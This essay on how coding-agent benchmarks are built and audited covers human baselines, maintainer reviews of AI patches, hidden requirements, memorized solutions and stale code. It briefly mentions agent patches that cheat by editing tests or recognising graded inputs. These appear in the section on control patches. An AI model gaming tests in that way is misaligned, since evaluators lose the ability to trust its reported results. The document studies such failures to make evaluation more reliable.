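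But the contractors and the models struggled in different ways. Contractors often didn't know the tools or techniques, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking data files). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. The exact ratios shouldn't be taken too seriously, because there are only four pairs of times and the models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are from 2024. It still seems clear that a time estimate for a private task means little unless the reader knows who was timed.

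Newcomers are better than employees for testing whether a specification is sufficient. An employee who passes the late-fee task may have remembered that the finance department rounds half-cents up, so their success shows little more than the reference solution did. A newcomer who passes must have found the rule or guessed it. Newcomers should already know the programming language and the main tools, and they need enough time to read the code.

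Employees can then help explain the newcomers' failures. If three newcomers used the wrong rounding rule, an employee can say where the right one comes from. If it's in a file the newcomers could have opened, they missed it, and the task is fair. If the employee learned it in a meeting, the task is underspecified. This takes minutes instead of hours because the employee doesn't have to attempt the task.

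The right group for measuring how long the work takes depends on the decision. A company choosing between an agent and a contractor should compare the agent with engineers new to the codebase. If it wants to know whether the agent would save its own engineers time, it should compare the agent with those engineers. In either case, whoever wrote the original change shouldn't take part, because they may remember the solution.

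### When reviewers reject changes that people had merged

Human work can also be used to check a grader. On SWE-bench Verified, every reference solution passes the hidden tests, because the benchmark's makers kept only tasks where it did. The original engineers therefore score 100% automatically, which makes 100% seem like the right comparison for an agent's score. In March 2026, METR published a study in which the projects' maintainers, rather than the tests, graded the same human changes.

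METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. Five models wrote the pull requests, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR asked the maintainers to review each pull request as they would in real life and either accept it or request changes.

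The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had already merged. METR told them that some of the pull requests came from people, but not which ones. They accepted 32 of the 47 (68%). Most of the rejected changes must have been close to acceptable, because on average the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to something they would merge.

METR used this 68% as the human baseline and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is

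34% / 68% = 50%

The hidden tests need no adjustment because all of the human changes pass them. With the maintainers' scores adjusted using the human changes, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points, so a study without the human changes would have overstated it by almost half. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards.

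Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches but also 10% of bad ones. If q is the share of patches that are good, they will accept 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) of all patches. For this to equal 34%, q has to be about 41%, not 50%. METR can't tell which figure is closer, because the projects had already judged all 47 human changes good enough to merge. Including a few deliberately faulty patches would have helped to measure how often maintainers accept bad ones.

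The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's own intervals leave this uncertainty out. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference could partly reflect how strict that person was.

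METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the hidden tests. To check, it showed them 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. That suggests false rejections were uncommon in these projects, although METR didn't pick the patches at random. The result is weak evidence about private benchmarks, because people haven't necessarily screened their tests in the same way.

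The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their scores from maintainers, but METR regards this as weak evidence because most of the difference disappeared when it counted only the models that were the best of their time. METR is more confident that tests overstate the length of task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions.

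The original engineers could revise their work after feedback, while the agents had only one attempt, so the study didn't compare people and AI under equal conditions. No one attempted the tasks from the issue text alone, so we can't tell from the study whether the specifications were sufficient. The 47 human changes do show how strict the reviewers were, which a reader needs to know before blaming an agent for a rejection.

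The same division works for a baseline in which people attempt the tasks themselves. Suppose engineers pass 60% of their attempts at a private benchmark and an agent passes 38.8%, as the best one did on Real-SWE. The agent is then at about 65% of the human level. But if all the human failures came from four impossible tasks out of ten, removing those tasks would be better than dividing by 60%, because dividing would still give an agent credit for guessing a missing rule.

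### Cost, secrecy and skill

METR paid developers $150 an hour for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). These developers had worked on their own repositories for five years on average, so most newcomers would probably cost less. At that rate, a baseline of ten tasks, with three people spending four hours each on every task, would cost $18,000. That seems affordable for a company that sells evaluations or code.

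Human baselines cost much more for larger tasks. Paying three people to attempt each of *SWE-Marathon*'s 20 tasks would cost $360,000 even if every task took only 40 hours, the low end of the estimated range. Makers of such benchmarks therefore tend to estimate human performance instead of measuring it. Turing, for example, describes its private tasks as 10 to 20 hours of work for a senior practitioner, but its leaderboard compares only models.

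AI can also make these estimates. Epoch AI asked three frontier models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to the code of OpenAI's Codex. This method is practical for thousands of changes, but it can't show that a task is underspecified, because the models estimate the time needed to reproduce a finished change and don't have to work out what the change should be.

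A human baseline costs less if the agents are run first. If any agent passes a task without cheating, the task can be solved from the specification alone, so people don't need to attempt it. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 of the 100 tasks, so people would have to attempt at most 53. Those remaining tasks are also the most likely to be broken. Testing people on only those tasks would not give an overall human score, but it would find most of the impossible requirements for about half the price.

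Each person who takes part in a human baseline on private code is another person who sees the company's secrets. The benchmark's maker may have licensed the code only for its own use, and would then need permission to show it to contractors. Recordings like METR's would also contain the code, and if participants use an AI assistant, its developer may receive the code. A compromise is to recruit engineers from another team at the company that owns the code. They have presumably already signed a confidentiality agreement and don't know the system, though they may know some of the company's unwritten rules.

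A human baseline depends on the participants' skill and context. METR thinks its participants had much less context than ordinary employees, which made them slower, but were probably more skilled than the average engineer, which made them faster. A baseline by three specialists in billing software might show that a tax task is solvable without showing that most engineers could solve it. A benchmark's maker should at least report the participants' experience and how they were recruited.

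### Cheaper controls

ExpertCrowd-SWE reports no human attempts apart from the authors' own solutions, but its makers checked the graders more thoroughly than most. Its tasks have several weighted criteria and give partial credit, so a score can be anything from 0 to 1. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe three checks that every task had to pass. The reference solution must score 1, a change that only adds a comment must score 0, and the untouched code must also score 0, because otherwise agents could get credit for doing nothing.

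Many tasks also have control patches, which are changes written to test the grader:

| Control patch | What the grader must do | Tasks that have one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different valid solution | Pass it | 35 |
| A cheat, such as one that edits the tests or recognises the graded inputs | Fail it | 30 |
| A lazy attempt, or one that does nothing | Give it a low score | 42 |

In the late-fee task, a cheating patch could define `apply_late_fee` so that it always returns 125. This patch would pass the original test, which uses only one invoice, and the author would see the need to add more invoices. An alternative solution that named its function `add_late_fee` would fail, and the author would learn that the test was overspecified.

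But all of these checks could easily fail to catch the missing rounding rule. If the engineer who wrote the original patch also writes the alternative, they will round up again, because they take it for granted that the company rounds up. The alternative passes, and the grader looks fair. A control patch can reveal a missing requirement only if someone who doesn't know the requirement writes the patch, and a maker who arranges that has almost run a human baseline. The other 65 tasks have no alternative solution.

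Vrdoljak and colleagues have two further safeguards against missing requirements. Task writers may not make a task difficult by relying on facts that appear nowhere in the repository, and a senior engineer reviewed every task, along with trial runs by a frontier model. This review probably caught some problems, but the reviewer could see the reference solution and the grader, which makes it hard to notice when an instruction leaves something out.

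A human baseline would be especially useful for one task, which is to extend the compiler CirC so that it can export circuits in the hardware language SystemVerilog. All seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task may be very hard apart from one small criterion that is easy to meet, or the grader may require something that no agent could know, as in the zip-archive task. The reference solution scores 1 in either case, so its score cannot show which explanation is right. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit a sample of runs, but a few compiler engineers who had never seen the solution could provide more direct evidence by attempting the task.

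## How do missing requirements turn correct work into recorded failures?

A requirement can be missing from a task even when nobody was careless. The engineers who made the original change wrote tests to match what they had decided. This becomes a problem when a benchmark uses those tests to grade someone who wasn't part of the discussion.

It usually happens in four steps:

1. A user reports a problem, describing what went wrong and perhaps what they would like instead.
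2. The project's developers discuss it. They settle names, wording and unusual cases, and may decide to fix related problems at the same time.
3. An engineer writes the code and the tests together, so the tests refer to whatever the developers chose.
4. A benchmark author takes the user's report as the specification and the tests as the grader, and leaves out most of the discussion.

In the original project, a test can call a helper function by name without causing problems, because the same engineer wrote the test and the code together. The name becomes a requirement only when the test is used to grade someone else's patch.

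### A function name that the issue never mentions

The specification for pylint-4551, a task in SWE-bench Verified, is a user's report about pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. Pyreverse comes with Pylint, which checks Python code for errors. The user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the optional notes in code that give the type of a value. The user's example was a small class with a parameter `a`, marked as text, and the user wanted to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram.

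OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company gave up on the benchmark, describes a task that involves producing diagrams. The engineer who fixed the original problem added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by name. If an agent puts the same logic inside an existing function, or calls its new function `read_type_hint`, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. The agent's work is recorded as a failure even if its diagrams are correct.

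A model might still guess the right name, since `get_annotation` follows the same pattern as `get_visibility`, an existing function that the test file imports on the same line. But an engineer who chose a different name would have done nothing wrong.

The benchmark's makers could rewrite the test instead of giving the agent the name. The new test would run pyreverse on a small class and check the diagram, which is what users care about. The makers would then have to decide whether to accept both `String` and `str`, Python's own name for text, because the user only asked for "something like" `String`.

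### Three issues, one description

SymPy is a Python library for exact mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the specification for sympy-18199, the function misses an answer. In the user's example, where a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17, it doesn't return x = 0, which is a solution because 17 divides a exactly. An agent can fix this with a small extra check.

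The original pull request also fixed two other issues in the same function. According to its notes, the function now supports composite moduli, which are values of p that aren't prime. Supporting these is a much bigger job than the described fix. For example, suppose p = 15 and we want each x from 0 to 14 for which x² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. One way to solve this is to work with 3 and 5 separately. Dividing x by 3 must leave 1 or 2, and dividing it by 5 must leave 2 or 3. Combining these conditions gives the four answers 2, 7, 8 and 13. The task's description doesn't include any of this, but the hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI reports that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

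OpenAI called tests like pylint's "narrow", because they accept only one way of doing the job, and tests like SymPy's "wide", because they cover work that the description leaves out. Loosening the tests wouldn't fix the SymPy task, because somebody did want support for composite moduli. The benchmark's makers would have to add the text of the other two issues to the task description or remove the tests for them.

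### Hidden cases and hidden requirements

Hiding the tests is fair in itself. In the late-fee example, the agent isn't shown the test's $83.00 invoice and shouldn't need it, because its code should work for any amount. That invoice is a hidden test case, a new example of a rule the agent could determine, whereas a hidden requirement is a rule it had no way to determine.

Aggarwal and Hu propose counting a detail as settled if the specification states it or leaves only one reasonable choice. If an issue asks for "a clear error" when a user picks an unknown export format, a test that requires the exact message "Unsupported format: 'xls'" is unfair, because other clear messages would also satisfy the request.

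Aggarwal and Hu's example of a fair test involves a function, `round_half`, that turns 2.5 into 2.0 when it should give 3.0. The hidden test also checks that −2.5 becomes −3.0, which they treat as the only reasonable reading. But a competent engineer could follow the rule in JavaScript's built-in rounding function, which turns 2.5 into 3 but −2.5 into −2. If an example invented to show a fair test has a second reasonable answer, reviewers are bound to disagree about some real tests.

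*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation, has a stricter version of the rule. A failed check counts against the agent only if several conditions hold, including that the expected behaviour was "achievable" and "knowable". The behaviour expected by the pylint-4551 test is achievable, since the original patch passes, but it isn't knowable.

Tasks can be hard without hidden requirements. *FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents extend a feature over several stages, traces the first failed expectation in each of 60 failed stages to its source. The specifications stated the expectation explicitly in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, the agent could have found it in the starting repository.

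An import error doesn't prove that a test is unfair. In the same benchmark, 44.1% of the missing names appeared in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% in an earlier stage's. A reviewer who sees a missing name in a test log still has to check whether the agent was told about it.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude tasks with these faults. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for problems including unclear descriptions and unfair tests. This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), and the benchmark's 500 tasks came from the remainder.

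In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it picked 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported.

Reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Of all 138, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI concluded that these faults made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

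*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against reading the 59.4% as a rate for the whole benchmark, because the audited tasks were a selected hard subset. Such a subset tends to contain a higher share of broken tasks.

The audit does give a minimum fault rate of 16.4%, since 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty even if the other 362 were all sound. Epoch AI had confidently put the rate at 5% to 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had approved every change and three annotators had checked every task. But maintainers who approve a change don't check whether a stranger could have reproduced it from the original bug report alone. For comparison, the two model judges that Aggarwal and Hu used to detect overspecified tests flagged 23% of the same benchmark.

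OpenAI's audit had no comparison group. If the engineers had also reviewed some tasks that o3 solved every time, without knowing which were which, readers could see how often the engineers find fault with tasks that models can do. The pylint and SymPy examples are convincing, but it's hard to say how many of the 82 are as clear.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In the same February post, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July it published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

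This time an automatic filter went first. It read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two separate ways:

| Review | Who judged each task | Broken tasks | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-assisted | AI agents that could read and run the code, then a researcher | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
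| Human | Five experienced engineers | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

OpenAI put this at about 30% of the benchmark. Unlike the 59.4%, this figure is a share of all the tasks, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults the filter missed would raise it.

The human figure could also be too high. The engineers reviewed tasks that a filter had already selected, and they could read its analysis after forming a first opinion. They judged from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, whereas the AI agents had the whole repository. OpenAI says this access helped the agents tell true underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code resolves. An engineer who looked less at the code might have mistaken some discoverable requirements for missing ones.

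OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. The examples below come from outside SWE-Bench Pro.

| Fault | Effect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail over a detail that the prompt left open | The function name in pylint-4551 |
| Underspecified prompt | Correct patches fail because the tests check something extra | The two missing issues in sympy-18199 |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass | The late-fee test with no paid invoice |
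| Misleading prompt | Agents that follow the text fail | scikit-learn-26194 |

*SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix issues and prove the fixes correct, describes a scikit-learn issue in which a user reports thresholds greater than one and suggests capping them at one. The developers instead put positive infinity at the start of the list of thresholds, and the hidden test checks for it. The word "infinity" does not appear in the public text. An agent that follows the user's suggestion will fail the test, so agents that follow suggestions more closely are more likely to fail.

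Unlike the other faults, low-coverage tests raise scores, because they let incorrect work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%. Without these tasks, the share of tasks flagged falls from 34.1% to about 25% in the engineers' review, and from 27.4% to about 23% in the agent-assisted review. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks are likely to reject correct work, and most of the gap between their totals comes from low-coverage tests. This subtraction is rough, since the engineers often gave a task several labels.

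The reviewers agreed less about why a task was broken. The engineers' labels overlapped with the fault types from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The disagreement matters because the repair depends on the type of fault.

### Does a missing name really cause the failure?

The audits show that faulty tasks are common among those that models fail, but not how many of these tasks the models would have passed if the faults had been fixed.

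Ding's October 2026 study found hidden names in about a quarter of SWE-Milestone's tasks. The failure rate was 80.6% for units of work with a hidden name and 48.4% for comparable units without one. Ding calls the problem a specification-oracle gap. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a program's output is right, which here means the hidden tests.

If the two groups are comparable, the hidden names account for about 32 of the 80.6 points, or two-fifths of the failures in the first group. But a test usually depends on a new name because the change added something new, and adding a feature may be harder than fixing a bug, so some of the 32 points could reflect that difference in difficulty.

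An experiment can separate the two by giving agents the missing information and changing nothing else. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) did this on 68 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In each task, either the new code defines a name that the new tests use, or the new tests define a name that the new code uses. Three models attempted every task with different hints. One hint gave only the names. A fuller one gave the declaration, which includes the name, the kind of object, the file it belongs in and, for a function, its signature (the inputs it accepts).

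One task adds locale detection to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The names-only hint would be `get_best_parsable_locale`. The declaration also includes the new file, `locale.py`, and the function's parameters, which are a module and an optional list of preferences.

| Model | Solved with no hint | Solved with names only | Solved with declarations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 38 (55.9%) | 37 (54.4%) | 50 (73.5%) |
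| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 (10.3%) | 15 (22.1%) | 20 (29.4%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 (2.9%) | 7 (10.3%) | 10 (14.7%) |

All three models did better with declarations than without a hint, so missing interface details seem to cause failures. Names alone made no difference for Luna, the strongest of the three, possibly because it could already work out many of the names but not where the functions belonged or what inputs they took. In the same study, a model rated how hard each detail would be to recover without the reference solution, where 2 means convention narrows the choice and 3 means the original author chose freely. Names averaged 1.88 and signatures 2.45, which fits that explanation for Luna's result.

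The size of the effect is much less certain. Each model attempted each task only once per hint. Luna's total fell from 50 to 45 with a one-sentence description added to each declaration, and to 39 with a longer description as well. Extra information shouldn't make a task harder, so luck or distraction can apparently change the total by 11 tasks, almost as many as the 12 Luna gained from declarations.

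Most of the weaker models' failures also remained when the models had the declarations. MiniMax M2.5 still failed 58 of the 68 tasks. Some of those tasks may have other faults, but Luna solved 50 with the same declarations, so many of MiniMax's failures must be due to the model rather than the tasks.

The researchers argue that their rule for choosing names is the smallest one that works, because any name it leaves out can't cause a false failure. That may be true of names, but tests can depend on other things. Their hint wouldn't help with sympy-18199, where the function already exists and the missing requirement is what it should do, or with the Django date form whose test requires the string "0-0-0".

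Closing those gaps means describing behaviour, which can give away the solution. For the Ansible task, a full hint is thirteen times as long as the declaration and tells the agent which command to run, which locales to prefer and which error to raise. *SWE-Proof* met the same problem when writing formal specifications for a minority of tasks, where no specification could match the tests without revealing something absent from the public text. In those cases, *SWE-Proof* revealed the missing information and recorded that it had done so. This seems right for a test of programming ability, since failing to guess an unstated requirement doesn't show how well an agent writes code.

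### How the way a task is made affects its gaps

Ding found that hidden names are common in tasks specified by release notes and rare in tasks that people screened or wrote to fit the tests. This makes sense, because people write release notes to tell users what changed, and users have no interest in the name of an internal helper.

Automatic task-building produces many hidden requirements. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that builds tasks for diagnosing why agents fail. In 255 of 1,451 rounds of building, its reviewer found that the checker imposed an unstated requirement, and in 92 it found that nobody could follow the instruction as written. These counts cover drafts, so they show how often the faults arise, not how often they remain in finished tasks. The system also runs each draft to confirm that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails, but the reviewer rejected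 638 drafts that had passed this check, for these faults and others.

Specifications can need rewriting even when they are written from the tests, which seems the surest way to avoid gaps. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks that build on one another, used this method. Its rules told the writer to treat the tests as the only source of truth, name the public functions that the tests import, and describe behaviour and unusual cases without mentioning the tests. When two models both failed a task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for behaviour that the tests required but the specification omitted. A later review still rewrote 22.7% of the specifications, though missing requirements may not have been the reason in every case.

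Behaviour is harder to check than names. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, tries to check it by splitting the task's text into separate requirements, typically 15 to 60, and probing whether a solution meets each one. If the reference solution conflicts with the text, the auditor follows the text and records a finding about the task. Careful writing probably removes hidden names more reliably than hidden behaviour, because a writer can list every name in a test file but can't as easily list everything they take for granted.

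### Passing an unfair test from memory

Models pass quite a few tests that require something an agent can't know, although every agent should fail them. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 38 of the 68 tasks with new names without being told the names. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures, fewer than the 200 broken tasks in the lower of its two counts. Low-coverage tests explain some of this difference, but the agent-assisted review put only about 30 tasks in that group, so the best model must have passed at least two dozen tasks with one of the other three faults.

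Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent can pass such a test by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the repository or recalling it from training. Inferring it is a skill employers would pay for, but recalling it doesn't help with code the model has never seen.

In the task django-14725, users had asked Django for a way to let a set of web forms edit existing records without creating new ones. The developers added an option called `edit_only`, and the hidden tests use that name, though the problem statement doesn't require it. OpenAI read GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task and found that the model recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1, noted that the code might be from before then, and implemented the parameter.

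Django's release notes are public and many web developers know them, so this isn't exactly cheating. But the notes describe a decision the developers hadn't made when the issue was written, so the model effectively had a longer specification than the one in the task. A model without that information could write equally good code and fail because it named the option `allow_new`.

OpenAI first suspected this kind of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned the problem description and the exact change to the code. These conversations show that the models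 had memorized this material, but don't establish whether they used it in ordinary attempts. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence because the memorized detail appears in the attempt itself.

Remembering a solution helps most on the faulty tasks. A strong agent can work out the solution to a fair task, so remembering it may only save some time. On pylint-4551, remembering `get_annotation` can determine whether the agent passes. The more unfair tests a public benchmark has, the more its scores depend on what each model's training data happened to include.

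Aggarwal and Hu suggest testing this by asking models for the missing details, first with only the issue text and then with the repository, and comparing models released at different times. A model that names `edit_only` without seeing any code is probably recalling it, while one that needs the code is more likely to be inferring it.

An agent that faces a hidden requirement in private code has little to recall, so it can usually only infer the detail or guess. A benchmark on private code would therefore give lower scores than one on public code with the same share of unfair tests, even if the work were equally hard. This may explain some of the drop in scores on private code that people attribute to its difficulty.

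## When is outdated code in the repository a fair difficulty, and when a fault in the task?

An agent working on private code has to infer whatever the instruction leaves out, mostly from the existing code. The shorter the instruction, the more the agent depends on that code being up to date. But most old projects contain stale code, meaning code, tests or documentation that no longer match how the system is meant to behave. An agent that takes a missing rule from stale code can work carefully and still fail.

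Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured how readily agents copy existing code. Four agents extended a small task-management program, making six choices where either option would work, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. With no similar code to copy, all four preferred the same options. When the existing code consistently used the opposite option, they switched in 359 of 360 trials. The instructions did tell them to follow the project's conventions, as many real projects do. Following existing code is usually good practice, but it also spreads outdated rules.

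### A criterion for stale code

Real-SWE requires that expected behaviour be stated or reasonably discoverable. This suggests that stale code is a fair difficulty if the repository and the supplied tools contain enough evidence to identify the current rule, and a fault in the task if two readings remain after a careful search and the grader accepts only one. If the grader accepts both, as the tests in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did, the ambiguity does no harm.

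| Kind of staleness | What a careful engineer could discover | What only a colleague could tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments or documentation that describe old behaviour | What the code does now, and often when it changed | Which is right about what the code should do |
| Abandoned or half-finished code beside the live version | Which version the program runs | Which version the team means to keep, if both still run |
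| Existing tests that enforce old behaviour | That a test contradicts the instruction | Whether behaviour that the instruction doesn't mention should change too |
| Dependencies or environments that have moved on | Which versions are installed | What a vanished web page or service used to return |

### Outdated comments and documentation

Some outdated documentation slows an agent down without making it fail. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) picked an outdated line from the instruction files of each of three real projects. Two Claude models then fixed 22 bugs over 732 runs, with the relevant line left unchanged, corrected or removed.

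In one project, the file gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs, but they fixed the bug in 79 of 80, the same number as with the corrected command. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra actions per run, a third more than usual. This is a fair difficulty, because the missing folder shows the command is out of date. An agent still has to read the output, because in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs the first check after the fix ran no tests and the harness reported it as a success.

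It is harder to tell which source is out of date when both describe something that works. In Xu and Wu's 40 projects, for example, the instruction file might call for `print` while all the existing code used logging. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the file is stale or sets a new policy that nobody has applied to the old code yet. In a real repository, commit dates often settle this. If the code switched to logging after someone wrote the line about `print`, the line is probably stale. If the dates don't help, the only way to find out is to ask a colleague.

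A benchmark's maker can fix this problem with little effort. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Whether a stale file changes the score depends on what the tests check. Without the added sentence, Claude Code passed the tests in every run, even though most of its choices followed the stale file. Codex CLI failed in 17 of 80 runs, and in all 17 it had rewritten working code to match the file. Those failures are the agent's fault, because each project came with tests that would have exposed the damage.

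Deleting a stale document seems to be better than leaving it in place. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had agents choose between a better and a worse way of writing something, in projects where the existing code showed the better way. They chose the better way every time when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard called for the worse way. Correcting the document is better still. After Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted an outdated location from one project's instructions, agents still guessed the old location in 20 of 80 runs.

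False comments can mislead models too. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case where GPT-4o worked out a function's output correctly, then accepted a false comment that the key step had no effect. That model is old, and a careful engineer could catch this kind of error by running the code.

Running the code can't show whether a comment about what it *should* do is correct. Suppose the billing program rounds half-cents up, but a comment next to the calculation reads "finance rounds half-cents to even". Either the comment is outdated or the code has a bug. If nothing else in the repository mentions rounding, a test that accepts only 125 cents for a late fee of 124.5 cents is unfair, because the solver has no way to know which rule is right.

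### Abandoned code beside the live version

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put deleted code back into 34 open-source Python projects without removing the current code. They kept 200 cases in which the old code broke at least one test file and asked agents to clean up. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 23% of the tasks. On average it deleted 76% of the lines it should have, but leaving some old code in, or deleting something the program still needed, could be enough to fail.

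These tasks lack some evidence that a real engineer would have. Yuan and colleagues removed each project's commit history and gave all the files the same date so that agents couldn't look up what had been added. An agent could still trace which functions the rest of the program uses. That may be enough to identify the live version in most cases, and a human baseline would show whether it is.

Makers of private benchmarks have to remove commits made after the snapshot, because those contain the solution. Removing the earlier commits as well can turn a fair difficulty into a fault in the task, because they may be the only record of which of two functions replaced the other.

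The location of the old code also matters. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted a pattern in 96% of trials when it appeared in three files that handled the same kind of data as the new code, but in only 4% when the three files handled a similar kind of data. An abandoned function in the nearest file could therefore mislead an agent even when there are several current examples elsewhere.

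In a half-finished migration, the old and new code both run, so checking which version runs won't show an engineer which one to follow. Suppose the billing program calculates discounts with an old function that rounds up and refunds with a newer one that rounds to even, and customers rely on both. The team may be moving everything to the newer function, or it may have tried that function on refunds and given up. An engineer adding late fees would have good precedent for either function, so the task would be at fault if its tests accepted only one.

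### Tests that enforce the old behaviour

Suppose the instruction is to add a late fee, but an existing test checks that an $83.00 invoice still totals $83.00 a month after it was due. The test contradicts the instruction, so a careful engineer would update the test. An agent that leaves the fee switched off to keep the test passing has made a mistake.

Now suppose another existing test checks that reminder emails quote the original amount, and the instruction doesn't mention emails. If the hidden tests require the emails to include the fee, the existing test is evidence for the wrong answer. The task is at fault unless something else in the repository shows that emails should always quote the current total.

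Benchmarks usually keep outdated tests out of the grader, because the reference solution would fail them, but the agent still sees those tests in the repository. Benchmarks made of successive changes need an extra rule, since a later change can make an earlier task's tests obsolete. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a benchmark that stops applying an earlier test once the developers have deliberately changed the behaviour it checks.

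Agents aren't very good at recognising outdated tests. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, gave agents 314 code changes from ten Java projects and asked them to update the tests. They used F1 to score how well the agents identified the affected tests. F1 combines the share of affected tests an agent found with the share of its choices that were right. Seven combinations of model and harness all scored between 45.7% and 49.4%.

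The average score was only about 36% for tests that still passed but no longer checked the new behaviour properly. In the HTML tool jsoup, for example, a change affected where the program put line breaks, but one test removed all line breaks before comparing the output. Agents mostly ran the tests and repaired whatever failed, so they had no reason to look at this one. The scores may be a little harsh, because they measure agents' edits against the original developers' edits as if those were the only right answer.

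### Dependencies and environments that have moved on

An agent can often check which versions a project uses. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes a task in a project tied to old versions of Django. The agent assumed a newer version and rewrote a method in a style that didn't fit the old ones. The project's configuration and installed packages showed the right version, so the difficulty was fair.

Even a careful solver will fail a task that needs a web page or package that has disappeared. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that changes to packages, web services or online content had affected 12 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair. Cheaper AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. Rerunning them can still miss a change that affects only other valid solutions.

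A reference solution can also fail because of the conditions of the rerun. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that the reference solutions for two SWE-Bench Pro tasks failed every time, but the logs contain network errors, so the cause may be that the reruns had no internet access.

A larger study suggests that ageing environments explain only a small share of failed reruns. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the reference patches of three benchmarks in which agents try to make programs faster, with three rounds on each of four types of cloud machine.

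| Benchmark | Tasks | Couldn't be scored in every run | Met the benchmark's own standard in every run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSO | 102 | 4 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 0 | 411 |

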